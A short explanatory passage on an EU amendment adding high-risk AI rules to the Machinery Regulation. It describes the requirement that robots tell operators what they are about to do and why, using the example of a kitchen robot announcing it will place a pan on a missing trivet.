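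An amendment in force since July 2026 requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and concluded that standards in general have been slow to catch up.

The regulation requires a machine of this type, where relevant, to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. This could help even with assumptions that nobody has written down. If the robot announces that it is about to put the pan on the trivet, somebody in the kitchen may notice that the trivet isn't there.
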